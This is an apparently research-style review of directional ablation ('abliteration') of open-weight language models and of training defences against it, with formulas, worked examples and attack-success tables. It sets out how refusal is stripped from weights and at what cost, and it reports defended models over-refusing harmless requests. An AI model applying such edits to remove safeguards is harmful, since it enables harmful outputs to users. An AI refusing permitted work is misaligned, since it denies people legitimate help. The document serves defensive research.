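# Do newer open-weight models contain defences against directional ablation?

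## How directional ablation removes refusal, and what the question asks

Directional ablation, or abliteration, edits a language model's weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. It needs direct access to the weights, so it is used on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The technique dates from 2024 and spread quickly. In 2026 the developer of a competing method reported that directional ablation no longer worked well on the latest models, which raised the question of whether companies have begun to build resistance into the weights they publish.

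### Open weights and trained refusal

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. "Open source" is a stricter label that also covers things such as the source code and training data, and only some open-weight models meet that standard.

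A company that hosts its own model can filter inputs, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it gives up that control when it publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of an open-weight model can switch off any filter that comes with it, and nobody can recall the copies. The paper notes that OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after outside testers found the model excessively sycophantic, but could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that an update helps only where downstream developers choose to install it. Any protection meant to last after release therefore has to be in the weights themselves.

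Most of that protection is refusal, which a model learns late in training. Pre-training on vast amounts of text leaves a model able to write about nearly anything, including harmful subjects. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, some of which pair harmful prompts with refusals. According to earlier work cited in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a training mix with only about 5% refusals is often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Developers may add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of the model's answers as a reward.

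None of this necessarily deletes what the model learned in pre-training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) stress in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that the harmful knowledge remains in the model, so someone who removes the refusal may not need to teach the model anything.

### The residual stream and the refusal direction

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its result to it, so the stream at any point is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands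 in a large one, which leaves room for layers to send different information along different directions. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

Because the stream is a sum, parts of it can be subtracted. If a piece of information lies along a single direction, one can measure a vector's component along that direction and subtract it, leaving everything at right angles to that direction unchanged.

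Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal behaves very much like such a piece of information. They ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, recorded the activations (the values in the residual stream), and averaged each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives the difference in means:

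d = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Dividing d by its length gives the refusal direction, r, a vector of length 1. The calculation yields many candidates, one for each place in the network where one could take the averages, and the team kept the one that had the best effect on refusal and the least effect on everything else. The name describes what the direction does, but Arditi and colleagues concede that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name.

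To remove the direction from an activation h while the model runs, one computes

h′ = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts that component. The permanent version does the same thing to the weights. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream,

W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix and rrᵀ is the matrix that projects any vector onto r. Take any input x. The component of the new output along r is r·W′x = r·Wx − (r·r)(r·Wx), and since r·r = 1 this comes to zero. No edited matrix can write along r any more, and because the stream is nothing but a sum of writes, nothing along r ever gets into it. Arditi and colleagues prove that the two versions are equivalent. The weight formula is also the one that Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, a paper proposing a defence, give for the attack they want to stop.

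The 2024 study covered 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Before editing, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates and led the models to produce unsafe answers. Adding the difference in means to the activations on 100 harmless instructions made the models refuse them. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

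Removing the direction might stop refusal only because the edit damages something that refusal depends on. The reverse test showed that adding the direction causes refusal, which makes it much more likely that the direction controls refusal. The models otherwise seemed intact after the removal, scoring about as well as before on three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around misinformation and stereotypes, where the largest model of each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues think this makes sense because many of its questions resemble requests that a model refuses.

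They call the paper an existence proof and warn that its findings may not hold for models they did not test, including future ones.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions instead of thousands, and the average activation was (4, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless prompts. The difference is (3, 0), and dividing it by its length, 3, gives r = (1, 0).

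Now take one harmful prompt, with activation (3, 2). Its component along r is 3, and the edit gives

(3, 2) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 2)

If a later layer triggers a refusal when the first coordinate is above 2.5, halfway between the two averages, the model refuses this prompt before the edit but not after it. The weight version achieves the same result by changing W. The matrix I − rrᵀ has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so multiplying W by it sets the first row of W to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

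The second coordinate, though, has come through untouched. If the model can also read from it that the prompt is harmful, the refusal survives.

The second coordinate can carry such information even though both groups average 1 on it. For example, half of the harmful prompts could be at (3, 2) and half at (5, 0), with every harmless prompt at (1, 1). The averages are still (4, 1) and (1, 1), and r is still (1, 0). After the edit, the harmful prompts are at (0, 2) and (0, 0), and the harmless ones are at (0, 1). A layer that triggers refusal whenever the second coordinate is far enough above or below 1 will still do so for every harmful prompt and for none of the harmless ones. The difference in means misses this because the harmful prompts' deviations from 1 cancel out.

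The edit makes the two averages identical in any number of dimensions, since (I − rrᵀ)d = 0. So any remaining difference between the harmful and harmless prompts the editor used, at the point in the network where the editor took the averages, must be in something other than the average. A real model may also represent the same information along a different direction in another layer, or recompute it from another token.

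Several published defences start from this gap. Brugere and colleagues, for instance, train a model so that the harmful and harmless groups overlap along r but the model still refuses harmful requests, so its refusals must depend on something the projection cannot remove. Researchers disagree about how much of a "second coordinate" ordinary models already have, with some finding that refusal takes up several directions and others that one is enough.

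### The claim about the latest models

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) is a newer method of removing refusal that optimises a change to the weights against a stated objective, without estimating a refusal direction. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, quotes the developer's argument for ARA, which is that older models "can usually be decensored quite easily with standard abliteration", but directional ablation "tends to be woefully inadequate" on the latest generation.

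This is weak evidence for a trend. It comes from a note attached to proposed code, written by a developer who was recommending a method, and the comparison that Young traces in it covers only one model, gpt-oss-20b. Still, someone who spends a lot of time removing refusal from new models is well placed to notice if it gets harder, so the remark was worth testing properly. Young ran what appears to be the first independent test, comparing older and newer releases from the same developers, and found that removal had not become uniformly harder.

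Even if the developer is right about at least some models, that would not show that anyone had defended them, because an edit can fail for three different reasons.

One is a built-in defence, in which the developer trained or edited the weights before release to make refusal harder to remove. Safety training done for another purpose, such as resisting manipulative prompts, does not count, even if it also makes refusal harder to remove.

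Resistance that a developer did not plan is incidental. Young's possible sources for it include architectural changes that let part of the removed direction back into the stream, later layers that compensate for the edit, and a poor estimate of the direction. The training method may matter as well. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied three post-training methods to three models and found that the method, and not only the data, changed how the models compute refusal. Training on written-out reasoning that justifies each safety decision produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. A company could adopt that method to improve a model's judgement about borderline requests and also change how the model responds to directional ablation, without having considered ablation.

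In the 2024 paper, Llama 2 would have looked robust to directional ablation if it had been tested only with Meta's default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). With that prompt, the edited 7B model gave harmful answers to only 22.6% of 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, compared with 79.9% without it. For the 70B model, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. The edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to between 74% and 80% of the requests either way. Llama 2 came out in 2023, the year before the paper introduced the technique, so Meta can hardly have designed the model to resist it.

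The remaining explanation is that the newer model may have refused more harmful prompts from the start. For example, an older model might refuse 60 of 100 harmful prompts before the edit and 10 after it, while a newer one refuses 85 before and 35 after. Residual refusal, the share of harmful prompts that a model still refuses after the edit, is then 25 points higher in the newer model. But the edit removes 50 refusals in both models, and the 25-point gap existed before it.

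In this example, the older model kept a sixth of its original refusals (10 of 60) and the newer one kept about two fifths (35 of 85), so the newer model did resist more by that measure. Both ways of counting are valid, so any claim that a model "resists" has to include its baseline refusal rate (the rate before the edit) and the method of comparison.

The explanation also affects what to expect next. A developer can maintain and improve a defence it added deliberately, but resistance that came with a particular architecture or training recipe may disappear unnoticed in the next release. And a defence that works by making estimates of the refusal direction inaccurate may be of little use against ARA, which doesn't estimate that direction.

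### Why harmful fine-tuning is a different threat

An older, cheap way to remove safeguards is to train the model further on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues, who compromised a model's safety training with ten adversarial examples for less than $0.20. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. Arditi and colleagues estimate that directional ablation of a 70B model costs less than $5.

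Harmful fine-tuning requires examples of harmful answers and a training run, while directional ablation requires only prompts and no training. But fine-tuning does not always require access to the weights. Qi and colleagues also carried out their attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident, whereas directional ablation is deliberate.

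Another difference is that fine-tuning can teach a model something new, whereas directional ablation only gives access to what it already knows. Kuo and colleagues note that in practice attackers often use fine-tuning just to remove refusals, so the two methods frequently have the same result.

Defending a model against harmful fine-tuning does not protect it against directional ablation, or vice versa. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM, two defences designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, and found that directional ablation still raised the rate of harmful answers from models that had them. Brugere and colleagues treat harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat with its own defences and do not test INSEP against it. According to Casper and colleagues, research on tamper resistance has so far concentrated on fine-tuning, with much less work on other ways of changing the weights. When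 a developer calls a release "tamper-resistant", the first thing to establish is therefore which kind of tampering it means. A model that fully resisted directional ablation would still be open to fine-tuning, against which Casper and colleagues see no prospect of a complete defence. In their view, enough data and enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and a developer can at most make the work onerous.

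## Training a model to refuse after its refusal direction is removed

The most direct way to prepare a model for directional ablation is to apply the attack during training. The developer removes the refusal direction from the model's activations, gives the model a harmful prompt, and adjusts the weights until the model refuses anyway. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a model trains on the attacks it should withstand. Four published methods do this: ReFAT, DeepRefusal, Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART) and Fail-Closed Alignment. In each case, researchers fine-tuned chat models that companies had already released, so the results show that a developer could do this before release but don't show whether any developer has.

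### The training loop

The methods differ in detail, but most of them follow the same loop:

1. Estimate the refusal direction r, usually from the difference in means.
2. Give the model a harmful prompt x and remove r from the activations as they pass through the layers. The weights stay the same, and the change lasts only for this one run through the network (a forward pass).
3. Measure how likely the model still is to give a refusal y. The usual penalty, or loss, is −log p(y | x, r removed). If the model gives the refusal a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1, and at 1% it is about 4.6. A backward pass through the network then works out how to change each weight to reduce the loss.
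4. Add a second loss on harmless prompts, with nothing removed, which grows if the model's answers to them get worse or drift away from the original model's.
5. Update the weights, estimate r again, and repeat.

Without the loss on harmless prompts, a model could score perfectly by refusing everything. Most of the training sets therefore include some harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The finished model runs with its refusal direction in place. If someone later removes the direction, the model has already learned to refuse without it.

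The direction needs re-estimating because training can move it. Suppose, in two dimensions again, that every harmful prompt is at (4, 1) and every harmless one at (1, 1), so that r = (1, 0). Training with r removed might teach the model to mark harmful prompts in the second coordinate as well, which moves them to (4, 5). Removing the old r now leaves harmful prompts at (0, 5) and harmless ones at (0, 1), which are still easy to distinguish. But the difference in means has become (3, 4), so the new refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), which covers both copies of the information. Removing it sends harmful and harmless prompts alike to (0.16, −0.12). To keep refusing after the direction is re-estimated and removed, the model has to keep the information in a form that the difference in means misses, or recompute it elsewhere in the network.

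### One direction, re-estimated or fixed

The oldest of the four methods is ReFAT, which Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, a few months after Arditi and colleagues described directional ablation. The ReFAT researchers all had positions or internships at Meta, which publishes the Llama models. They mainly wanted a low-compute defence against jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer. They found that four different kinds of jailbreak shift a harmful prompt's activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, making the prompt resemble a harmless one. When they restored the component along that direction to its usual level for harmful prompts, the jailbreaks stopped working. They could therefore simulate a range of attacks during training by removing the direction, without searching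 for each one.

ReFAT estimates a separate direction for each layer, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, and repeats the estimate every four training steps. It removes the directions from the later layers about half of the time, so that the model also keeps practising refusal under normal conditions. Averaged over the training examples, the loss is

L = −½ log p(refusal | harmful prompt, directions removed) − ½ log p(refusal | harmful prompt) − log p(helpful answer | harmless prompt)

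Yu and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer. When the refusal direction was removed, ReFAT lowered this rate from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama 3 8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma 7B. Fine-tuning on the same data without the removal step lowered it only to 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2%. Nearly all of the reduction on Llama therefore came from training with the direction removed, while on Gemma the extra refusal examples alone accounted for more than half of it. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed by less than a point.

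The method also needed little compute. Each weight update took an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 2,566 forward passes and six backward passes for R2D2, an earlier defence that searches for new attack prompts during training.

Removing the refusal direction still had some effect on the defended Llama. When asked how to steal someone's identity, it opened in the chatty tone that the attack tends to produce, then declined.

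In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the basic idea but computed the direction only once, before training. They checked that adding it makes the model refuse harmless prompts and that removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. During training, their method, DeepRefusal, removes the direction at random. It selects each layer with probability one half, then each token in a selected layer with probability one half, so it removes the direction at about a quarter of the possible places. The model therefore has to recover from a partial loss of the direction at any depth in the network and at any point in its answer.

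DeepRefusal also starts some of the training answers with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and teaches the model to break off and refuse. This is meant to counter prefilling, in which an attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. Xie and colleagues ran the whole procedure, a single pass through about 6,500 examples, in around 45 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

Their headline result, a cut of about 95% in attack success, covers six kinds of attack, most of which do not involve removing a direction. For direction removal alone, attack success fell from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama 3 8B and from 78.9% to 0.0% on Gemma 7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% on Llama 2 7B. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score hardly changed, but its MT-Bench score for conversation quality dropped from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. The defended model also refused 29% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to tempt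 models into over-refusal, compared with 39.5% after ordinary refusal training on the same data.

These percentages are not directly comparable with ReFAT's, because the two teams used different prompts and judges and removed the direction in slightly different ways. Against the undefended Llama 3 8B, Yu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 53.3% of prompts and Xie and colleagues' on 92.5%, so it seems ReFAT was tested against the weaker attack.

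They also disagree about re-estimation, which is central to ReFAT. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, attack success on Llama 3 8B was 75.8%, hardly better than the 77.7% they got with no removal. They found that the recomputed direction was unstable and often failed their checks. That may be right, but something else may have gone wrong in the run. Prefilling attacks succeeded 76.2% of the time against this variant, compared with 0.4% for the full method, although changing the direction should not affect that part of the training. With a different direction for each layer, the rate stayed at 0.4%.

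Other researchers have had trouble with ReFAT too. Coalson and Hong (2026) left it out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its results. Brugere and colleagues found that it gave Qwen2.5 7B little protection. ReFAT's 2024 figures are best treated as the first demonstration of an idea, on models that are now old.

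### Making harmful answers less likely

ART, from Kuo and colleagues, simulates the edit on the weights instead of the activations, which is closer to what an attacker does to a downloaded model. Every ten training steps, it finds the version of the edit that makes harmful answers most likely and trains the model against it.

It also has a different target. ReFAT and DeepRefusal raise the probability of a refusal, whereas ART lowers the probability of a harmful answer. Let C be the edited model's cross-entropy on a harmful answer, which is the average of −log p over its tokens and is high when the answer is unlikely. ART minimises

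L = −log(C + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The gradient of this loss is −∇C/(C + ε), so the push is strong while the harmful answer comes easily and weakens as it becomes unlikely. If the loss were simply −C, training would go on pushing equally hard and could damage the rest of the model. ART computes the gradient on the edited weights and applies it to the unedited ones, together with a second term that keeps safe responses likely in the unedited model. Nothing in the first term specifies what the edited model should do instead of complying. It might refuse, or it might produce something useless.

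Kuo and colleagues intended ART as an add-on for other safeguards, and tested it with SEAM and TAR, two defences against harmful fine-tuning. Training took only 200 steps on Gemma 3 1B and 1,000 on Llama 3.1 8B. Attack success under directional ablation was as follows:

| Model | Existing defence | Without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 93% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 1B | SEAM | 80% | 64% |
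| Gemma 3 1B | TAR | 76% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 99% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SEAM | 98% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TAR | 83% | 67% |

The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 10% to 20%. ART achieved roughly that when added to SEAM or TAR, with reductions of 16 to 21 percentage points, but the reductions were 44 and 34 points on models with no other defence. ART alone also protected better against directional ablation than ART combined with either SEAM or TAR. Adding TAR is useful because ART does not protect against harmful fine-tuning, which succeeded 76.6% of the time on the original Llama, 76.8% with ART, and 43.0% with both TAR and ART.

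The 49% attack success rate comes from a harder test than DeepRefusal's lower figures. On Gemma, Kuo and colleagues tried many versions of the edit and counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if any version produced a harmful answer. ART also made Gemma refuse some everyday requests. With no other defence in place, the model's refusal rate on a standard set of these requests rose from 0% to 11% when ART was added.

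### Removing every direction found so far

Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in ordinary models is fail-open, like a lock that releases when something breaks. A model may have several directions that affect refusal, but removing one is usually enough to disable refusal. They want refusal to be fail-closed, with several independent mechanisms so that it continues when some of them fail.

Fail-Closed Alignment tries to build refusal mechanisms one at a time, over ten rounds of training. Each round starts with the difference in means and adjusts it by gradient descent to find a direction in the current model that causes refusal when added and prevents it when removed. The model then trains to refuse harmful prompts with every direction found so far removed at once. Because this disables the mechanisms already found, the model can reduce its loss only by developing another.

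Removing several directions takes more care than removing one, because they may not be at right angles to each other. Take r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and the activation (3, 2, 4). Removing r₁ gives (0, 2, 4). Removing r₂ from that gives (−1, 1, 4), which has a component along r₁ again. Coalson and Hong therefore compute a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the directions on the list, make them the columns of a matrix Q, and subtract everything in that space:

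h′ = h − QQᵀh

In the example this gives (0, 0, 4), and the model has only the third coordinate left to work with.

The loss for each round is

L = −log p(refusal | harmful prompt, all listed directions removed) + λ · KL(original ‖ trained)

KL divergence, computed here on harmless prompts, measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, and λ sets its weight. Coalson and Hong set λ to 1. They used 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless prompts, and in nearly all cases had the original model write the example answers. They suspected that training on another model's answers would teach the model that model's style along with the refusals. On Gemma 2 2B, training on ready-made answers led to more successful jailbreaks than training on the model's own.

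The joint removal was essential. Coalson and Hong also trained a version of Llama 3 8B by removing only the newest direction in each round, and then removed all ten directions from both models. The comparison version gave harmful answers to 97% of the harmful prompts, while the model trained with joint removal did so for 1%. Yet both models had five directions that noticeably increased refusal of harmless prompts when added. A model can evidently have several refusal directions and still stop refusing when all of them are removed.

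The effect of the later rounds is less clear. The last five directions were barely active on any prompt, harmful or not. Coalson and Hong think that by this stage the model may have been encoding refusal in a nonlinear way that a search for directions misses. If so, other direction-based methods might also have trouble finding it.

This training takes more computation than DeepRefusal. Each update needs about two forward and two backward passes, and each of the ten rounds uses roughly 10,000 examples. The total is still small compared with a company's normal post-training. Coalson and Hong estimate that a developer could cut the computation about eightfold by using fewer rounds, a quarter of the data, and low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed).

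### When the attacker makes a different estimate

Each of these methods trains a model against particular estimates of the refusal direction, but an attacker can use different ones. This is Brugere and colleagues' main objection to ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART. Harmful and harmless activations remain separable after training, so an attacker can make a new estimate from other prompts or at another point in the network. Brugere and colleagues designed their own defence, INSEP, to target this separation.

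Xie and colleagues' results are good evidence of the problem. They attacked their defended models using the refusal direction from the original model, and then using one newly estimated from the defended model. On Llama 2 7B, the attack succeeded on 0.0% of prompts with the old direction and 36.9% with the new one.

On Llama 3 8B, the gap between the old and new directions depended on how often training removed the refusal direction. With a removal probability of 0.3 per coin toss, rather than 0.5, ablating the old direction succeeded 11.1% of the time and ablating the new one succeeded 73.5% of the time. A developer who tested that version only with the old direction would have thought it fairly well defended. At 0.5, ablating the new direction succeeded 3.3% of the time in this set of runs. Raising the probability to 1 reduced that to zero but increased over-refusal from 28.5% to 49.5%.

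To see whether DeepRefusal depended on one way of finding the direction, Xie and colleagues also tried three other constructions on the defended Llama 3 8B. None succeeded on more than 1.3% of prompts. Coalson and Hong got a less reassuring result when they tested both DeepRefusal and their own method with two estimates, the difference in means and a direction found by optimisation. The table gives attack success for each, in that order:

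| Model | Undefended | DeepRefusal | Fail-Closed Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5% / 63.5% | 1.0% / 2.5% | 1.5% / 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0% / 93.0% | 16.0% / 37.5% | 0.0% / 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0% / 93.0% | 0.0% / 22.0% | 0.0% / 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% / 44.0% | 9.0% / 6.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

On the undefended models, it made little difference whether the refusal direction was optimised or estimated as a difference in means, except on Gemma 2 9B. Against DeepRefusal, the optimised direction did far better on both Gemma 2 2B (by 22 points) and Llama 3 8B (by 21.5). With the repeated rounds of Fail-Closed Alignment, the gap was only 1.5 points on Gemma 2 2B. It was still 17 points on Llama 3 8B, even though the model had trained against directions found in the same way as the optimised one.

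Coalson and Hong's figures for DeepRefusal also differ greatly from those published by its developers, Xie and colleagues. Coalson and Hong measured 16.0% on Llama 3 8B, compared with the developers' 0.2%, and 1.0% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 36.9%. One result is higher and the other lower, so a generally tougher test cannot explain the differences. Differences between training runs may be part of the reason. If so, a developer would need to test its own defended model rather than rely on the published numbers.

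A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too much. Coalson and Hong tested a version of Llama 3 8B that was trained on refusals after harmful openings, without removing any direction. Its attack success was 2.0% with one estimate and 16.0% with the other, lower than DeepRefusal's. But it answered only 26% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, compared with 98% for the original model, 70% for DeepRefusal and 92% for Fail-Closed Alignment. Much of its apparent resistance probably came from being more likely to refuse any prompt.

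Yu and colleagues found that some jailbreaks still worked on their defended Llama when they got it to use Italian or very colloquial English. The refusal direction had been estimated from plain English instructions, so they recommend using more varied prompts. This should help when an attacker estimates the direction from unfamiliar prompts, though no set of prompts will cover everything an attacker might use. Coalson and Hong instead suggest adding more mechanisms. Kuo and colleagues are more pessimistic about the approach. None of the defences they tested brought attack success down to the level of an unedited model, and they conclude that robust safety will require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

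Fail-Closed Alignment has the best results of the four on changing estimates, but Coalson and Hong removed only one newly estimated direction or the ten that training had already found, so it is unclear how well their models would refuse if several new ones were removed. Prefilling, which anyone with the weights can do, still drew harmful answers from the defended Llama 3 8B at least 83.5% of the time. Coalson and Hong did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They warn that such models may refuse through different, possibly nonlinear, mechanisms and that the method may not carry over to them directly.

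## Spreading refusal through longer answers and earlier training

All the training methods above simulate the attack. A developer could instead change the training data so that refusal never becomes concentrated in one direction. Directional ablation removes one component of the residual stream, so a refusal signal spread over several components should at least partly survive. Researchers have tried to spread the signal by using longer refusals, more varied opening words, and safety material in pre-training. The benefit depends partly on how many directions refusal already occupies in ordinary models, which is disputed.

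### One direction or many

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for directions that cause refusal when added and stop it when removed. They found whole regions of such directions. Take N perpendicular unit vectors and combine them in any non-negative amounts:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

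The combinations form a cone, and the team trained the vectors so that every direction inside it would control refusal. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed to support more dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions increased.

A five-dimensional cone does not necessarily protect a model against an edit that removes one direction. If removing any single direction in the cone stops refusal, the cone provides no backup and gives an attacker more directions to choose from. Refusal survives only if another direction still produces it after one is removed.

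Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken a perpendicular one in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore set a stricter test, under which two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activations just as closely aligned with the other at every layer. Several directions came close to passing, and on Gemma 2 2B removing several of them together suppressed more refusals than removing one. This is good evidence of partly separate mechanisms. But in Coalson and Hong's tests, removing only the difference in means made the same model answer most harmful prompts, so the other mechanisms gave it little protection.

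Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared different kinds of refusal using eleven sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer and questions that treat the model as a person. For each set, they computed a difference-in-means direction in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. But adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded, with one producing terse confusion, for example, and another moral disapproval.

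Removing the directions gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues removed each of the eleven directions from each of the three models and counted how many refusals on a mixed set of prompts turned into answers. In 27 of the 33 cases, fewer than a quarter of them did. But removing a single direction estimated from all eleven sets together turned 87.1% of refusals into answers on Qwen 7B, 81.1% on Gemma 2 9B and 69.5% on Llama 3 8B. The different kinds of refusal evidently share a large common component, and one direction can capture most of it if the estimate is good. A tester who uses a narrow set of prompts could therefore mistake a poor estimate for resistance to ablation.

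*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether a model represents a request as harmful from whether it is about to refuse, a distinction that the term "refusal direction" can blur. The team's blog post of the same name describes a test in which they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding a harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request in normal use. A reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, so the result may undermine the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal. The team replied that the direction may work in a shallower way, by directly eliciting words that the model uses to refuse. If so, it might produce "No" regardless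 of whether the model considers the request harmful, which would make the test less conclusive.

If Zhao and colleagues are right, directional ablation can remove refusal and leave the recognition of harm in place. That recognition would be a real example of the untouched second coordinate in the two-dimensional model above, and a defence could tie refusal to it. *HARC* (2026), a fine-tuning method, couples the harm and refusal directions to resist jailbreaks.

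These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because models seem to represent refusal in many dimensions but control it largely through one. Young cites other work consistent with this, including a study in which Pan and colleagues found that one dominant direction governed refusal in Llama 3 8B, while smaller ones, such as one for role-play, adjusted it. Young also notes that an attacker may not have to remove many directions even if a model represents refusal in many dimensions.

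Some evidence suggests that the number of signals feeding into refusal also matters. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that refusal in an OLMo model depends on a one-dimensional part of what the model represents about harm, and that this is why a one-direction edit removes refusal without affecting comprehension. Two models whose refusal depended specifically on harm were easy to edit cleanly, but one whose refusal drew on broader information was not. This pattern is what we would expect if spreading refusal works, though three models are too few to establish a rule and the paper reports only a correlation across them.

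### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that ordinary refusals are easy to remove because they are short and nearly identical. Llama 2 7B, for instance, repeatedly opens refusals with "I cannot provide". The team trained models to give an extended refusal consisting of a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. When asked how to spoof email addresses for phishing, such a model explains what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques, and then says why phishing is wrong.

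Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned three small chat models on only 10,000 examples. Of these, 4,289 were harmful prompts from four public collections, each paired with an extended refusal written by GPT-4o. The other 5,711 were ordinary instructions with helpful answers, included to keep the models useful. They then estimated new refusal directions from each trained model, which is a fairer test than reusing a direction from the original model. They tried every candidate and reported the one that removed the most refusals while keeping at least 70% of answers coherent.

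The table gives scores before and after directional ablation. Refusal is the share of 550 harmful questions that the model refused. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Refusal (%) | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Coherent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 → 20.7 | 47.5 → 46.8 | 14.1 → 18.5 | 100 → 100 |
| with extended refusals | 100 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 | 16.7 → 20.1 | 100 → 89.1 |
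| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 21.6 → 22.4 | 100 → 100 |
| with extended refusals | 100 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 | 23.7 → 25.4 | 100 → 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 60.9 → 59.6 | 24.1 → 24.7 | 100 → 100 |
| with extended refusals | 100 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 | 26.7 → 49.5 | 100 → 96.2 |

The training itself lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and raised perplexity by 10% to 18%. Directional ablation then damaged the models further, especially the smallest, whose perplexity nearly doubled. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal was entangled with the model's other abilities. This helps defenders, because an attacker who removes the refusal gets a worse model.

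Baseline refusal explains little of the result. The training raised it by about 7 points on the Qwen models and not at all on Llama, while the gap after the edit was 72 to 83 points. The choice of judge does not explain the result either, since Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, measured refusal after the edit at 89.3% to 94.6%. But both judges sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so they may have counted some garbled text as refusal. About a tenth of the edited Llama's answers were incoherent.

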